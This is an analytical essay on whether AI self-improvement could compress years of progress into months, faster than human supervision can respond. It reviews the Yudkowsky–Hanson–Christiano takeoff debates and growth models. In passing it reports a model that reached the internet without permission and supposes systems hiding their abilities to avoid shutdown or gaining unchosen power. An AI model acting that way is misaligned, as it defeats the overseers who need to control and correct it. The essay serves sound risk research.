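# Will AI progress be compressed into a short burst, or stay gradual enough for human supervision?

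## What is in dispute

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use it to build its successors. If AI systems take over most of the research that improves them, each improvement may speed up the next, and advances that would have taken years may arrive within months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes I. J. Good, who named this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 and argued that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would also surpass every human at designing machines. Other people who study AI expect progress to stay slow enough for humans to test each system, find its faults and fix them before a much stronger one replaces it.

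The dispute is about whether AI progress will accelerate and whether human supervision will keep up, and answering one question does not settle the other. Supervision could keep up with accelerating progress, because AI also helps the supervisors, and it could fall behind even if progress continues at a constant rate.

### Models, compute, benchmarks and agents

A developer trains an AI model by using software to adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are close to what the developer wants. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run, and a large run can now last three months or more. The developer can get a better model by buying more compute, or by improving the software side (data, algorithms, code and procedures) so that the same compute achieves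 more. New chips and the factories that make them take years to produce, but a developer can use a software improvement almost at once.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers, that researchers use to compare models. An AI agent is a model with a goal and access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It carries out a series of actions instead of returning one answer.

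METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. This length, called the agent's time horizon, is the time a skilled person would take to do the task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons at first doubled about every 7 months and have doubled about every 3 months since 2024.

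### How much acceleration counts as compression

"Compression event" has no settled technical meaning. The closest to a standard definition is Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration driven by AI itself in which years of advances arrive within months or less. Here, compression has that meaning. Its opposite is gradual supervised growth, in which capability rises slowly enough for people to test, understand and correct each generation before a much stronger one replaces it.

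The definition needs a baseline, and the choice matters a good deal. At the older pace, with the time horizon doubling every 7 months, two years of progress amount to about 3.4 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3 months, the same progress takes about ten months. So anyone who takes the older pace as normal could claim that a mild compression has already happened. Chan and colleagues mean something stronger, since they contrast an intelligence explosion with the "rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years". If the recent pace is the baseline, two years of progress are eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, and fitting them into six months would require a doubling roughly every three weeks.

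Chan and colleagues admit that a precise operational definition is still missing. In an earlier, stronger version of the claim, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a decade of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold gain, arriving in a year or less.

Whether progress counts as fast depends as much on what is measured as on the baseline. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, describes a world in which AI improves gradually for years but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. That change would look slow to someone tracking the technology but sudden to someone tracking economic output.

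### The default trajectory

The default trajectory is the course AI development takes if no company or government deliberately paces it. Development was close to this course in the first half of 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and a lack of tools for coordinating a slowdown.

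Since then companies have paused or delayed some of their work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the end of November Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

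It is unclear which of these count as departures from the default. OpenAI stopped to repair its defences after a model had reached the internet without permission, but a company might do that without wanting to slow development. Anthropic's waiting period is intended to slow development, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that KTVU quoted in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The US government's accord with the leading companies is not clearly a departure either, because the milestones that CNA listed in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern auditors, board reviews and internal controls, and none limits speed.

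The default pace of AI progress is therefore partly hypothetical now. Measurements from before the summer of 2026 are fairly direct evidence of it. Later measurements may understate it, because the industry sometimes holds itself back.

### Speed, acceleration, continuity, predictability

People who argue about "fast" and "slow" AI progress often have different properties of the curve in mind.

Labels for the speed of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, are misleading because researchers define them differently. AI Impacts, a research group, describes two scales. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first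 doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times what the world economy has ever sustained. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

Progress accelerates in the sense relevant to compression when its doubling time shrinks. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so its proportional rate doesn't change, even though each doubling adds more than the last in absolute terms (from 1 hour to 2, later from 64 to 128). Ord shows that growth with a shrinking doubling time can take more than one form. Some curves reach infinity at a finite date, which everyone takes as a sign that the equation has stopped describing reality. Others overtake every exponential but remain finite at every date. A doubling time that shrinks for only a year or two would be enough for compression.

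Continuity is about the size of the steps. A discontinuity is a single jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress can be compressed without a discontinuity if each system is only a little better than the last but a new one arrives every week.

Progress is predictable if observers could have seen it coming. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* ties predictability to continuity, which it describes as a measure of "surprise", but progress can have one without the other. A developer that trains a model on ten times the usual compute may get a large step that its researchers had forecast quite accurately. Progress along a smooth curve can also surprise everyone who expected the slope to stay the same.

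Timing can stay uncertain even when the law of growth is known. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model AI progress as a series of improvements that arrive at random moments, more often as capability rises, and calculate when capability becomes infinite. If each improvement adds 1%, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start in 90% of cases. If each one doubles capability, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. The uncertainty does not shrink relative to the time remaining as the date approaches. These figures illustrate a theorem, and Li and colleagues stress that they are not forecasts.

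Of the four properties, continuity is the one most often mistaken for safety. Li and colleagues also construct a case in which capability follows a perfectly smooth exponential, with no jump and no acceleration, and still leaves oversight behind. Write *A* for capability and *S* for the ability to oversee it. Capability grows in proportion to itself:

dA/dt = A

Developers divert a share θ of their AI workforce from capability research to oversight research, and they raise this share as capability grows, so that θ = 1 − 1/√A. Oversight research gets harder as it advances:

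dS/dt = θA/S

Suppose capability and oversight both start at 1. When capability has grown 100-fold, developers have moved 90% of the workforce to oversight, and oversight has grown about 13-fold. When capability has grown 10,000-fold, 99% of the workforce is on oversight, which has grown 140-fold. The ratio of oversight to capability keeps falling towards zero even though nearly all the labour goes to oversight.

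The result depends on how steeply oversight research gets harder, and Li and colleagues chose a value that would make the point. In a related version of the model, where the diverted share stays fixed, other values let oversight keep pace or pull ahead. Nobody has measured the real values, and the model also assumes that a simple ratio captures adequate oversight. Still, the example shows that smooth progress is not necessarily manageable.

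### Supervision as a cycle

Supervision takes time because someone has to notice a problem, work out its cause, decide what to do and correct it. The response time runs from when the problem arises to when the correction is in place. *Takeoff* gives the everyday example of "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording requests that get a model to break its rules. When people discover one, the developer can patch the weakness in the next version. This works unless the next version is so much more capable that the weakness becomes dangerous, or changes into something else, before the patch arrives.

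If the response time is *R* months and capability doubles every *D* months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) within one cycle. Suppose the cycle takes 12 months and an agent can complete one-hour tasks when the problem first appears.

| Doubling time | Growth within one 12-month cycle | The one-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3-fold | a little over 3 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | one working day |
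| 3 months | 16-fold | two working days |
| 1 month | about 4,000-fold | about two working years |

With a 7-month doubling time, current systems still resemble the one in which the problem appeared when the correction is ready, so engineers have a fair chance of applying what they learned. If the doubling time is 1 month, the system they were repairing is out of use by the time they finish. The doubling time is constant within each of the four rows, so none of them involves a jump or acceleration.

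The arithmetic does not measure how much harder supervision becomes with each doubling. Checking an agent's eight-hour task may take only slightly more effort than checking a three-hour one, or it may need expertise that the supervisor lacks. The 12-month response time could also change. Growth per cycle depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time, so supervisors who faced monthly doublings but had cut their response time to about seven weeks would see the same 3.3-fold growth as in the first row.

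How far AI could shorten response times depends on the field. Chan and colleagues point out that attack and defence in computer security are both largely digital, so AI may speed up both. Against a virus designed with AI's help, by contrast, people still have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it person by person. Institutions are slower still, since legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. If one step in a response takes a year, speeding up the other steps will not bring the total below a year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns more generally that the world would have to handle a series of major challenges far faster than its institutions were built to, with no time for slow trial and error.

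Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps to produce better AI. When the response time is much longer than the generation time, several new systems appear before anyone has corrected the first. Ord also warns that larger jumps between released models would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of intermediate power. Two developers could improve at the same average rate over a year, one through twelve small releases and the other through a single large one, and the second would give its supervisors much less to learn from.

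### Three expectations

Some people expect AI to jump from modest abilities to far beyond human ones in a very short time, perhaps days, with little sign in earlier systems that the jump is coming.

Others expect progress to be continuous but still too fast for human supervision. Each system improves only modestly on the last, but the improvements come so quickly that people cannot notice and correct problems in time. Chan and colleagues treat this as a serious but unproven possibility.

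A third group expects change slow enough to manage, because experiments, factories, regulation and the habits of organisations all hold the pace down.

Christiano expects what he calls a "slow takeoff", though he thinks this continuous change would remake the economy within years. He writes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that his disagreement with people who expect a sudden jump is mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists. He thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then. If he is right, there will be plenty of warning, but it is unclear whether anyone can act on it in time.

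## The arguments for a sudden jump, a fast continuous rise and slow change

The case for a sudden jump is the oldest of the three, and people developed the other two partly in reply to it.

### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described an "intelligence explosion" three years before he coined the term. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but matching the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" progress in science from then on, meaning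 far faster than science had ever moved. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) argues that a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is intellectual work. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

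The premises establish that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long the work would take. Each successor might improve only slightly on the last, or each step might be harder than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence yields a similar increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In 1962, Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

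### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed this gap as a question about returns. When an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself, each gain may lead to another at least as large, or the gains may shrink.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron produces is called *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1.

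The same arithmetic works for improvements. Suppose an AI's first improvement is worth one unit and each improvement leads to another worth *k* units. For *k* below 1, the total gain is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If *k* is 0.9, the AI gains 10 units in total. At 0.99 it gains 100, and at 0.999 it gains 1,000. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. So when *k* is close to 1, a tiny change in the design can make an enormous difference to the outcome.

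How long each round takes matters as much as *k*. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, and the reaction needed them to keep growing. If the neutrons that come out immediately had reached a *k* of 1.0006 by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI development, new chip factories are like the late neutrons and software changes are like the immediate ones. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration and says he isn't arguing by analogy.

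His own argument for a jump has four premises:

- An AI could make large gains by doing better computer science than its inventors.
- It could make them with hardware that it already has or can quickly obtain.
- It could keep reinvesting the gains until it had a huge advantage over humans in solving problems.
- It could turn that advantage into physical power, starting from the technology people already have.

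If all four are true, a single system could go from modest abilities to dominance without outside contribution. Yudkowsky wrote that the stage before superintelligence might last months or years, or only days or seconds.

### From ape to human

Most of the evidence for large returns comes from human evolution. As far as anyone can tell from the fossil record, natural selection did not need ten times as long for each successive improvement to the brains of human ancestors. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the improvement did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware either.

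Yudkowsky also points out that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, a more efficient brain would have evolved to be smaller, doing the same work while using less of it. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that better "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

He then argues that an AI would climb the same curve faster. Natural selection applied fairly steady pressure to the brain from outside. An AI that improved itself would supply its own pressure, which would grow as the AI became more intelligent, so progress that was steady under constant pressure would accelerate.

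Yudkowsky concedes that brain sizes are very weak evidence for the numerical size of the returns. He also discusses a rival explanation of human success, that people reached the moon partly because there are many of them and they can pass on what they learn through speech and writing. If a species crosses the threshold of being able to pass on knowledge only once, further gains in intelligence need not bring another leap of the same size. He suggests that humans may be only just across this threshold, since AI systems could copy themselves and hand over entire skills, but he doesn't claim that this settles the matter.

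Christiano argues instead that quite simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at science and technology, but evolution was barely selecting for either. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales shoot up overnight. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go.

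Yudkowsky grants that the curve should look somewhat different when people optimise for general ability. He still thinks it significant that brains selected for chipping flint and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. But this is a single case, and it came from evolution, which was not selecting for general ability. It shows that a modest change in design can have vast effects, but gives little reason to expect such a change in a field where thousands of people are looking for it.

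### Overhang

On Christiano's account, chimpanzees had unused potential. People debating AI call this an "overhang". An overhang exists when a resource, such as computing hardware or scientific knowledge, accumulates unused because one piece is missing. Once someone supplies that piece, a system can use the whole stock at once, so capability jumps even though the resource grew slowly.

A sudden jump could come from a new algorithm or from more hardware. If the world already has enough chips for much more capable AI, a developer who finds the right algorithm does not have to wait for more. For the hardware route, Yudkowsky imagines a design that can improve itself, but not quite enough for the improvement to sustain itself. An incautious group with a lot of money then runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power, which raises the value of every improvement and pushes *k* above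 1. He sees no way to put a probability on this scenario.

Christiano replies that a large overhang is also a large business opportunity, so competitors will use it up before it can produce a dramatic jump. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which was far better than its predecessors. Christiano says too few people had been interested in the problem to fill in the intermediate steps. He expects fewer such jumps once investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI.

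This reply works for overhangs that people can see and know how to exploit, but competition cannot remove an overhang that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Investment makes it more likely that someone will find the idea early, but it also pays for the hardware the idea would run on.

### One team against the rest of the world

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the idea of a single project racing ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008.

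Hanson asks the reader to imagine a firm called UberTool that develops tools to help it build better tools, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asks what would convince an investor that this could work.

He thinks the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team to do that. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

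Hanson thinks Engelbart would have done little better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate among a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, no single team can outpace the world, because most of the improvements it needs will come from outside the team.

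Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because Engelbart's tools helped his team but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. He also expected gains to stay with the project that made them, because the AI programs of the time had such different designs that it was easier to write new code than to borrow another program's knowledge.

AI development has since come closer to what Hanson expected on this point. Most leading language models share a basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and training one takes far more hardware than a small team could keep in a basement. But the leading companies also keep many of their recent methods secret, which helps an advantage stay with the company that has it.

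Hanson's argument is mainly about who would have the AI, though it is often taken as a case for slow progress. He has forecast that once machines can do human work, the world economy will double in somewhere between a month and a year. Even if thousands of firms shared that growth, supervisors would have very little time. He also thinks a local explosion is possible, though unlikely, and is glad that some people are working on it.

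### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as with the full version.

He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. As systems get better, each advance will take less human labour. Once an advance takes only a few seconds of human work, eliminating those seconds makes little difference, so full automation need not cause a jump.

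None of this means progress will be slow. Christiano agrees that AI-driven research leads to runaway growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that a continuous process can still end very quickly, because early systems speed up research a little, while later ones do most of the research.

Suppose, for illustration, that going from the first useful AI research assistant to AI far beyond human ability requires five equal steps, each of which would take human researchers two years.

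| Step | Speed-up from AI | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times | 19 months |
| 2 | 2 times | 12 months |
| 3 | 5 times | 5 months |
| 4 | 20 times | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 100 times | 1 week |

Ten years of progress happen in a little over three years. The first step takes more than half of that time, and little seems to be happening during it, while the last two steps fit four years of progress into about six weeks. Every system in the sequence has a predecessor that people could have studied, but they would have had only a week to study the predecessor of the final system.

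Yudkowsky challenged the argument in a series of exchanges with Christiano in late 2021. He accepts that mediocre systems will come first but questions how long that stage will last. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, a very short time on the scale of evolution. He argues that Christiano's premises don't rule out a mediocre stage that lasts five days.

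The stage might also be hard to see. Regulators can keep imperfect products such as self-driving cars off the market, so weaker AI might have little effect on the economy. A system that expected people to switch it off might hide its abilities. People might also track the wrong measure. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, roughly continued an old trend in how well models predict text. The trend did not show which new abilities would appear at that level. Christiano replied that he would happily forecast gradual change in whatever Yudkowsky cared about, such as jobs or revenue, if Yudkowsky would name something measurable.

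Christiano has the stronger argument that a useful intermediate stage exists, since AI companies already use their models to help build new ones. Alexander compares this stage to laboratories where interns do much of the research but still need a professor for the hardest problems. An AI could be in the same position for a while, but how long is a separate question. According to Alexander, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

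A gradual start would let people test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and get governments involved. But another commentator whom Alexander quotes thinks Christiano's world could be the more frightening of the two, because the strategic situation could change before anyone finishes carrying out a plan.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the worry from AI to everything that AI might help to invent. They argue that the number of human researchers grows slowly, while the amount of research AI can do grows much faster because developers keep adding chips and making better use of them. Once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort will grow at closer to the AI rate. They conclude that the world could plausibly see a century of technological progress in a decade.

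They ask the reader to imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, while people think and institutions act at their old speed. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. Twenty years' worth of change would happen in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law.

A tenfold speed-up would compress five years of progress into six months. This would not require a sudden jump or one company pulling ahead of the others.

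Nobody knows whether research effort turns into technology this readily. Many experiments take a fixed amount of time, and inventions outside software need materials, factories and trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion holds only if AI can find ways around enough of these delays. They also assume, partly to make the problem vivid, that institutions stay at the old speed, though officials could use AI too. But elections, court cases and negotiations between rival governments consist largely of people making up their minds, and better software may not shorten them much.

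### Invention, application and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the delays to keep change slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful applications, and the diffusion of those applications through firms and society, each of which moves at its own speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI changes the world only when people put it to use, so its effects will unfold over decades even if the methods improve very fast. Applications take longer to develop than methods because a product has to work reliably in messy conditions, and developers learn much of what they need only by watching people use it. Widespread adoption is slower still because firms must reorganise, workers must retrain and, in areas such as medicine, regulators must be satisfied that mistakes will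 be rare.

They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they wrote in a follow-up guide in September 2025 that a "normal" technology can still have large and unpredictable effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, and so expect that people can stay in control. A system may be very good at solving problems and still be able to do little if people limit its access to money, machinery and other computers. Engineers already manage systems they don't fully trust by restricting permissions, monitoring behaviour, auditing results and building in automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to shift towards this kind of supervision. They also think most firms will want control because an AI that its owner cannot control is a bad product.

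Much of the support for this argument comes from diffusion. If firms try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, they will find many of its faults while the stakes are low.

But AI research inside a laboratory needs very little diffusion. The company that invents a method also builds the application and is its first user. It has no customers to persuade and usually needs no regulator's approval to use its own model for programming or experiments, so it could start using an improvement the same day.

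Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect effort to flow towards such short loops. He compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns only 1.001-fold but can be reinvested every hour. Over a year, the second compounds to more than 6,000-fold. A developer, or an AI, that can choose between improving code and waiting for a new factory will work on the code first, as long as that work keeps producing gains.

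Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this reply, saying that their conclusion holds even if AI speeds up the invention of methods without limit, because applications would still have to spread through society. This answer is reasonable for the economy but weaker for supervision, because a company's own safety staff have to deal with each new system when it appears in the laboratory, long before most firms have adopted the previous one. For example, the OpenAI model that reached the internet without permission did so before any customer had adopted it.

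Their later piece, *Could AI slow science?* (2025), points out that scientists have been publishing ever more papers without a matching rise in real progress. AI could add to this output without easing the bottleneck, which may be human understanding. If research inside AI laboratories works the same way, a laboratory could write ten times as much code and run ten times as many experiments, yet improve its models only slightly faster. How much progress extra research effort produces is also the central question in formal growth models.

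### Which premises data could settle

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about whether the decisive gains come from a few insights that one team can keep to itself or from many small ones that spread to others. Researchers can already investigate much of this by recording how long competitors take to match the leading model, and whether its advantage came from one idea or from hundreds of adjustments. If leads lengthened as AI took over more of the research, that would support Yudkowsky's view.

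Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how long AI will be useful for research before it can rapidly advance that research on its own. Each year that AI contributes more and progress stays smooth makes a very short stage of this kind less plausible. But it doesn't rule out a later jump, because Yudkowsky also expects fairly steady growth until the jump. The two struggled to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on, and eventually settled for a bet about a mathematics competition.

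Christiano, MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI can keep improving rapidly without much experience from outside the laboratory. This is probably the easiest of the disputes to test. Companies can measure how much sooner a research project finishes when AI does more of the work, and outsiders can check whether the resulting models are better at ordinary jobs or only at the tasks they were trained on.

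Yudkowsky's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether a far more capable system could gain power that people had not chosen to give it. If experiments showed that the usual restrictions fail on present systems, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. If the restrictions held, that would count for less against Yudkowsky, because his claim is about systems much more capable than any researchers can test today.

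## Growth models of AI systems that improve AI

Growth models express the question about returns as equations. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an early one in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI running on those computers then takes over the engineers' work. Each doubling lets the AI do the next round of work in half the time. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings happen within four years.

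Engineers have needed more and more labour and money to keep computer speeds doubling. Solomonoff's toy model leaves this out, but the later models are meant to include it.

The direct forerunner of these models is the "compute-centric" model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this model, the share of mental tasks that AI can do depends on how much compute developers use to train it and how efficiently they use it. AI then does part of the research on chips and software, which raises the share further. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of these tasks to being able to do all of them. Much of that speed came from rising spending on chips. Many newer models hold the stock of chips fixed and are used to test whether better software alone could produce explosive AI progress.

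### The standard equation

Chan and colleagues set out the usual software-only model in the supplement to their paper. Its equation comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, *A* has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises.
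- *E* is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how much each one gets done.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff from extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of software quality divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

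If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows because they have already found the easier ideas. A company can maintain the growth rate by hiring more researchers.

Full automation changes where the labour comes from. If AI does all the research and developers make the software twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA*, where *k* depends mainly on how many chips the developer has. Putting this into the equation gives

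dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with software quality only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. (Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

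Automated researchers could far outnumber the thousands of human researchers that the leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily output by the tokens used per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

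The step *E* = *kA* holds exactly only when *A* measures how efficiently AI runs. Developers also use better software to train more capable systems, and it is unclear how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number rises in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord says the standard model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous without necessarily becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence whenever that was more productive.

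### A fast case and a slow one

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues average published estimates from three branches of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. When software quality doubles, ideas become about 2.01 times as hard to find, but the workforce also doubles, which makes research 2.64 times as fast. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2.64/2.01, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

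The calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements have been taking to double training efficiency. Each doubling is shorter than the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks.

If *r* is instead 0.727, the low end of one of the published intervals, and β is unchanged, then λ is about 0.73. Doubling the workforce then makes research only 1.66 times as fast, while ideas still become 2.01 times as hard to find. Each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take about eight years.

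| Doubling | Length if r = 1.39 | Length if r = 0.727 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 9.7 months |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 14 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 21 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 98 months |

After one year, software quality has grown about 13-fold in the fast case and 5-fold in the slow one. An observer with noisy data might have trouble telling which case they were in.

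Even in the fast case, progress speeds up little at first. The nine doublings take 17 months, compared with a little over 40 at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, an average speed-up of about 2.3. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when the last four doublings take just over three months instead of 18. If the curve continued, it would reach infinity less than two months later, so the model's fastest growth comes just before the point where its equation breaks down.

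### Estimates of r

The values in the fast case come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill published with the research group Epoch AI in 2025. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, approximated by the number of published papers, in each of three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error). The value of *r* is 1 if efficiency doubles whenever effort doubles, and 2 if it quadruples.

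Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Given their data and assumptions, there is a 90% probability that *r* for language models lies between 1.069 and 3.212. The 90% credible intervals for the other two fields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, include values above and below 1. If β stays at 1.01, nine doublings take about 34 years at *r* = 0.380 and less than six months at *r* = 3.212.

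The timing is also hard to estimate. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that their estimates of the ratio λ/β are still reasonable, even though the data are too poor to estimate each exponent well. But how fast progress accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. If both exponents were half as large, the ratio *r* would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

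The number of papers is also a crude measure of research effort. For example, language-model researchers borrowed an important design feature from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out the work that produced it. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* more directly, using OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it took up roughly that share of the research budget. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year over the same period. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold, while the estimate from paper counts is above it. The OpenAI estimate leaves out research done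 elsewhere, from which the company also benefited. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

Growth in compute may have inflated the estimates based on papers. While AI researchers were publishing more, they were also getting many more chips, and some of their ideas worked only because of those chips. The transformer, for instance, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Crediting all the progress to researchers therefore overstates what they could do if the number of chips stopped increasing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which matters because a software-only explosion is by definition a period in which compute hardly grows.

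Other omissions might mean the true value of *r* is higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as teaching a finished model to use tools. A single brilliant researcher might also achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case gains in capability would be worth more than the growth model implies. An *r* above 1 seems plausible, but the bias from compute is serious enough that I would not call it more likely than not without better data.

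### Compute for experiments

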